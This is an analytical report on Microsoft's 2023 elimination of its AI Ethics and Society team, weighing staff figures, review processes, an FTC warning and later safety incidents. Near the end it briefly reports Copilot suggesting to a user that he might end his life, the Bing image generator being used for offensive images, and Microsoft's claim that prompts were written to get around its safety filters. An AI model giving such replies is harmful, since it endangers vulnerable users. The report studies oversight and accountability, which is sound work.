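The cut probably weakened Microsoft's ability to spot harm early in a product's design, but the company's responsible AI work shows no sign of a general decline. Microsoft added staff during 2023, later rewrote its rules, and now reviews far more products before release than the Ethics and Society team could have handled. It is harder to tell whether anyone has taken over the team's own job, because Microsoft publishes figures on staff and reviews but not on that kind of work.

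### Early criticism

A Microsoft employee told Platformer that the layoff exposed the business and people to risk. Outsiders mostly treated it as a sign of Microsoft's priorities. Meyer found it easy to see the layoff as the removal of "bothersome friction" in a period of intense competition, and thought it sent a dispiriting message when both experts and the public were worried about AI. He also acknowledged that big technology companies were cutting jobs everywhere and that arguably redundant roles were an obvious target. He was writing the day after the news broke, which was too early to judge the layoff's effect.

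Two weeks later, *Microsoft and Amazon have cut their AI ethics teams* (Bove, 2023) described similar cuts at other companies, drawing on a Financial Times report. Meta had disbanded its Responsible Innovation team, about two dozen engineers and ethics researchers, in September 2022. Twitter cut its ethical AI team that November, less than a week after Elon Musk became chief executive. The team had known the cut was coming and rushed to publish months of research before he arrived. In March 2023, Amazon laid off the ethical AI unit at Twitch, its live-streaming service. The Financial Times also reported that Google had cut some responsible AI jobs, but Google called the claims inaccurate.

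Microsoft's decision looks more like Meta's than Twitter's. Meta said most of its team had moved to product teams, and most of Ethics and Society had moved to other groups before the final layoff. Microsoft also kept the Office of Responsible AI and the Aether Committee.

Bove's account of the leaked recording is less reliable. He wrote that executives had told the team that calls to slow down for ethical reasons "were not appreciated". Montgomery refused to reconsider the reorganisation, but he did not say this in the passages Platformer published.

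### The Federal Trade Commission's warning

Atleson, an attorney at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), published *The Luring Test* on 1 May 2023, the same day Crampton published her explanation of the cut. He wrote that it was "perhaps not the best time" for firms building or deploying generative AI to remove people who worked on ethics and responsibility. If the FTC, which enforces consumer protection law, investigated a firm that wanted to prove it had assessed risks properly, he added, "these reductions might not be a good look".

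Atleson did not claim that such layoffs were illegal. Under the law he described, a practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. Dismissing an ethics team does not meet that test by itself, but it could make a company's defence less convincing if one of its products later hurt people. Atleson said firms should also consider foreseeable uses of their tools, train staff and contractors, and monitor what happens after release. Microsoft could point to other employees who did those things.

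He warned that people may trust a chatbot more when its designers have it use personal pronouns and emojis. The team's remaining members had raised concerns about the same two features after the Bing launch.

Atleson did not name Microsoft or any other company that had cut ethics staff. The press made the connection when Nextgov's *FTC Issues Warning About Generative AI Misuse* paired the post with a Washington Post report of layoffs at Microsoft, Twitch and Twitter. Given the timing, Atleson probably had such cuts in mind, but nothing in the post shows that the FTC was investigating Microsoft over the team.

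Atleson's post was still on the FTC's website in May 2024, but the agency has since removed it. Gizmodo reported that in March 2025 the agency deleted more than 300 posts, most of them from when Lina Khan led it. New York University's programme on corporate compliance republished the full text of Atleson's post. Deleting the post did not change the law on unfair practices, but companies can no longer take it as a guide to the agency's current thinking.

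### Can embedded specialists replace a central team?

Microsoft's main answer to its critics was that responsible AI specialists achieve more when they work inside product teams. Crampton wrote in the Microsoft post of May 2023 that each core business group has a senior leader in charge of responsible AI in addition to its responsible AI champions, a model the company had borrowed from privacy and security. An embedded specialist can learn about a product's plans early and be present when the team makes decisions, while a small central team has to be invited and can work on only a few products at once.

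Joanna Bryson, a professor of ethics and technology at the Hertie School in Berlin, told Meyer that on a visit several years earlier she had found ethical principles embedded across Microsoft, and that she believed the company wanted to be on the right side. But she thought the effort was "probably not long-term stable" without the extra team in the centre. She did not explain why in the remarks Meyer quoted, but one plausible reason is that product teams have their own deadlines, and without a central group nobody has the job of keeping their ethics work going.

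Microsoft still had a central Office of Responsible AI. The company also runs central specialist teams such as its AI Red Team, which attacks Microsoft's systems to find weaknesses before outsiders do. According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026), this team carried out more than 100 operations in 2025. Microsoft evidently thinks some expertise works best in one place, so the general case for embedding does not explain why design research on harm should not be centralised too.

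The Ethics and Society team had little independence even before the cut, because it relied on product leaders' cooperation and the organisation that housed it could eliminate it. Specialists embedded in product teams may have even less, because their managers are trying to ship the product. According to Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report*, each group has a corporate vice president who is accountable for its compliance with responsible AI policies, and these executives sit on the Responsible AI Council. They can enforce the rules, but they also belong to the businesses that the rules constrain. Challenges from people with no stake in the product therefore have to come from outside these businesses, mainly from the Office of Responsible AI.

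Research on people who do this work supports some of these worries. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin, Smart and Katila, 2023) draws on interviews with technology workers whose job was to bring AI ethics into product development. The workers struggled to get attention for ethics in companies organised around product launches. Companies also rewarded measurable results, and ethical improvements are hard to measure. Frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships and shared knowledge the workers relied on. Those who raised ethical problems took on personal risk, especially if they came from marginalised backgrounds.

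Pressure to launch affects both kinds of specialist, so it does not show which structure is better. The finding about reorganisations is more awkward for Microsoft, which had broken up the team. People who moved into user research and design kept their skills, but a researcher who had worked beside engineers and designers with the same purpose may have become the only person in a group doing that work. Neither Ali and colleagues nor Widder and colleagues measured whether either structure made products safer.

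Microsoft's case is much stronger on the number of products it can review. According to the 2026 report, nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features went through review before release between July 2025 and June 2026. A team of seven would have had to handle about 350 each. Even at its peak of roughly 30 people, the Ethics and Society team would have had more than 80 per person, too many for the weeks of interviews and redesign that made it useful. A company this size needs people doing this work in the product teams, but it could also have kept a small central group for the hardest cases at little cost.

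### What the staff figures show

Crampton wrote in May 2023 that nearly 350 people at Microsoft worked on responsible AI. Of these, 129 did so full-time, and the rest did so as a core part of another job. They worked in policy, engineering, research, sales and other functions. She said the number had grown since 2017, but gave no earlier total, so her figures do not show how it changed around the time of the cut.

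By the end of 2023, the number of people working on responsible AI at Microsoft had passed 400. *Microsoft says it released 30 responsible AI tools in the past year* (Nguyen, 2024) reported the increase as 16.6 percent, which implies about 408 people. Microsoft said more than half of them now did this work full time.

The full-time staff appears to have grown faster than the total. If more than half of the 408 people were full time, there were at least 205 of them, 76 more than in May. The total had risen by only about 58, so the number of people doing the work alongside another job must have fallen. Some of them had probably gone full time, which would fit Crampton's promise in May to hire more people and assign more existing staff to the field full time. The shift matters because a full-time specialist is less likely to drop responsible AI when another deadline approaches.

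The Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group concerned with extreme risks from advanced AI, argued that the total of 400 or so people was small for a company with so many people building AI. In *Who's Actually Working on Safe AI at Microsoft?* (2024), it estimated their share at no more than 4 percent of Microsoft's AI workforce. It assumed that they did the work of 300 full-time employees, and divided 300 by 7,133, the data company glass.ai's estimate of Microsoft's AI staff in March 2023.

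Dividing 300 by 7,133 gives 4.2 percent, which is a reasonable rough estimate but not a true maximum, because counting everyone who worked on responsible AI would give 5.7 percent. Counting only the 205 or so known to be full time would give 2.9 percent. Microsoft's AI workforce had probably grown by the end of 2023, which would lower all three percentages. Microsoft's responsible AI total also includes salespeople and policy staff, whom glass.ai may not have counted as AI employees.

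The Center for AI Policy also objected that some of the work Microsoft counted as responsible AI in its first transparency report, published in 2024, looked more like market research, such as studying when programmers find code suggestions helpful. The 40-page report did not contain the words "catastrophe", "weapon" or "danger". Microsoft has since partly addressed this criticism. In February 2025 it published a framework for tracking AI capabilities that could threaten national security or public safety on a large scale, and it later expanded the framework to cover loss of control over AI systems. But the criticism has little to do with the Ethics and Society team, whose known projects dealt with people such as voice actors, artists and chatbot users.

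An increase in the total number of responsible AI staff doesn't show whether Microsoft replaced the team's work. If the company lost seven employees who interviewed people a product might harm, and hired twenty who test chatbots for offensive replies, the total would rise by thirteen even though the interviews had stopped. But former members might instead be doing the same work in other teams, perhaps with more influence. To find out, an outsider would need to know how many products get such research while their designs can still change, who does it, and how often product teams act on it.

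The 2025 and 2026 reports do not help much with this question. They describe the structure of Microsoft's responsible AI community and give training figures, but no headcount. In the 2025 report, Microsoft says that 99 percent of employees had completed a company-wide ethics course that included responsible AI. Designers who learn from such a course to notice a problem still need time to investigate it.

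### Rules and reviews since 2023

Microsoft's formal controls have become much more extensive. Microsoft says that in 2024 it reviewed every flagship model added to the Azure OpenAI Service, and every release of Phi, its family of small models, before making them available. It also introduced an internal tool that brings together the requirements of its Responsible AI Standard.

In 2026 Microsoft announced that it had rewritten the Standard. Microsoft's *Responsible AI in 2026* (2026) describes different rules for AI models, the platforms customers build on, and finished applications. Some requirements always apply, while others apply only in particular situations, such as when an AI agent can act for a user. The new Standard also covers AI that Microsoft buys from other companies for its own use. Microsoft says more than 80 employees from over 30 teams helped shape the rewrite.

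A large part of the team's job had been to make the principles easier to apply, and more specific rules should also do that. Staff preparing a generative AI release now answer a few factual questions, and the system directs them to the requirements for that type of product. This is an efficient way to handle thousands of releases, but it works best for risks that somebody has already identified.

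In 2025 the Office of Responsible AI launched the Emerging Technologies programme for risks that the rules do not yet cover. It gives early guidance to teams working on new capabilities, such as chatbots that remember past conversations and agents that operate a computer. This resembles the Ethics and Society team's former role of writing rules for areas that had none. The office has handled more than 1,900 Sensitive Uses cases since 2019, including over 450 in the year to June 2026.

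One of the new policies, the Sensitive Interactions Policy announced in Microsoft's 2026 report, deals with problems the team had raised about Bing in early 2023. It requires measures to prevent AI systems from behaving as if they were human and to help users avoid emotional entanglement, with stronger protection for young people. There is no evidence that the team's warnings led to the policy, but it came about three years after them, when a great many people were already using chatbots for personal advice and emotional support.

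Microsoft also still consults people outside the company about some products. Before it released Copilot Health, which helps people explore health questions, it consulted everyday users and more than 250 clinicians from over two dozen countries. It has also held workshops with teenagers about AI companions. These projects show that Microsoft still does the kind of research the team did. But Microsoft chose to publicise these examples, and a health product would attract careful scrutiny under almost any organisational structure.

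Microsoft's account gives the number and subjects of the reviews but not how many led the company to delay, change or cancel a release. A high number of reviews could therefore mean that reviewers prevent a lot of harm or that most products pass with few changes.

### How the remaining controls performed

The most serious allegation about Microsoft's controls came from Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. He told The New York Times in 2024 that Microsoft had tested a new version of Bing in India in 2022 without approval from the Deployment Safety Board, which Microsoft and OpenAI had set up to review powerful models before release. Microsoft dates the board's processes to 2021 and says the two companies used them for GPT-4. Some OpenAI employees believed that the version tested in India contained GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. Kokotajlo said the board learned of the test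 from reports that Bing was behaving strangely towards users, and then did nothing to stop a wider launch.

Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesperson, disputed this in the same article, which the NZ Herald republished. He said the tests in India had not used OpenAI models, and that a predecessor to the safety board had approved the first release based on GPT-4 in early 2023. Kokotajlo said others had told him about the missing approval, so his account was partly second-hand. But the journalist Keach Hagey later reported much the same thing in a book about OpenAI based on insiders' accounts. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an excerpt from the book, OpenAI's chief executive had failed to tell his board that Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without the joint committee's approval. Hagey's sources may overlap with Kokotajlo's, so the two accounts may not be fully independent.

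If the allegation is true, it shows that a formal review could fail because a product team went ahead without it. But it isn't evidence that eliminating the Ethics and Society team made such failures more likely, because the test took place before the layoff and no available account describes the team as having a role on the safety board.

Other problems came after Microsoft eliminated the team. Nguyen recounts that in October 2023 people used Bing's image generator to make pictures of cartoon characters flying planes into the Twin Towers. In early 2024 a data scientist named Fraser asked Copilot, the successor to Bing's chatbot, whether he should end his life. It first told him he had a lot to live for, then suggested that he might not. Microsoft told Fortune (2024) that such replies came only from prompts written to get around its safety systems, and that it had strengthened its filters.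 Fraser denied using any trick.

In March 2024 Shane Jones, a Microsoft engineer, wrote to the FTC and Microsoft's board about Copilot Designer, the company's image generator. He said it made offensive and harmful images too easily, according to an Associated Press report carried by Fortune (2024). He had also met US Senate staff. The FTC confirmed receiving his letter but would not comment further.

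Microsoft never withdrew the tool, according to AIWI, an organisation that supports AI whistleblowers. Some users found that prompts like those Jones had described no longer worked, which suggests that Microsoft tightened its filters. AIWI found no public information on whether the FTC or Microsoft's board had acted on his requests.

These cases show gaps in Microsoft's safeguards, but they are weak evidence that the layoff caused those gaps. Bing's chatbot had already gone badly wrong before the layoff. The team's known memo on image generation was about artists, not offensive pictures. The team also probably could not have forced Microsoft to act.

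Jones's complaint raises a question about how employees can object once they are outside a team whose job is to do so. In the 2026 report, Microsoft says it has updated its whistleblower policy and process, partly to address concerns about AI. Microsoft does not say how many employees have used them to raise such concerns.
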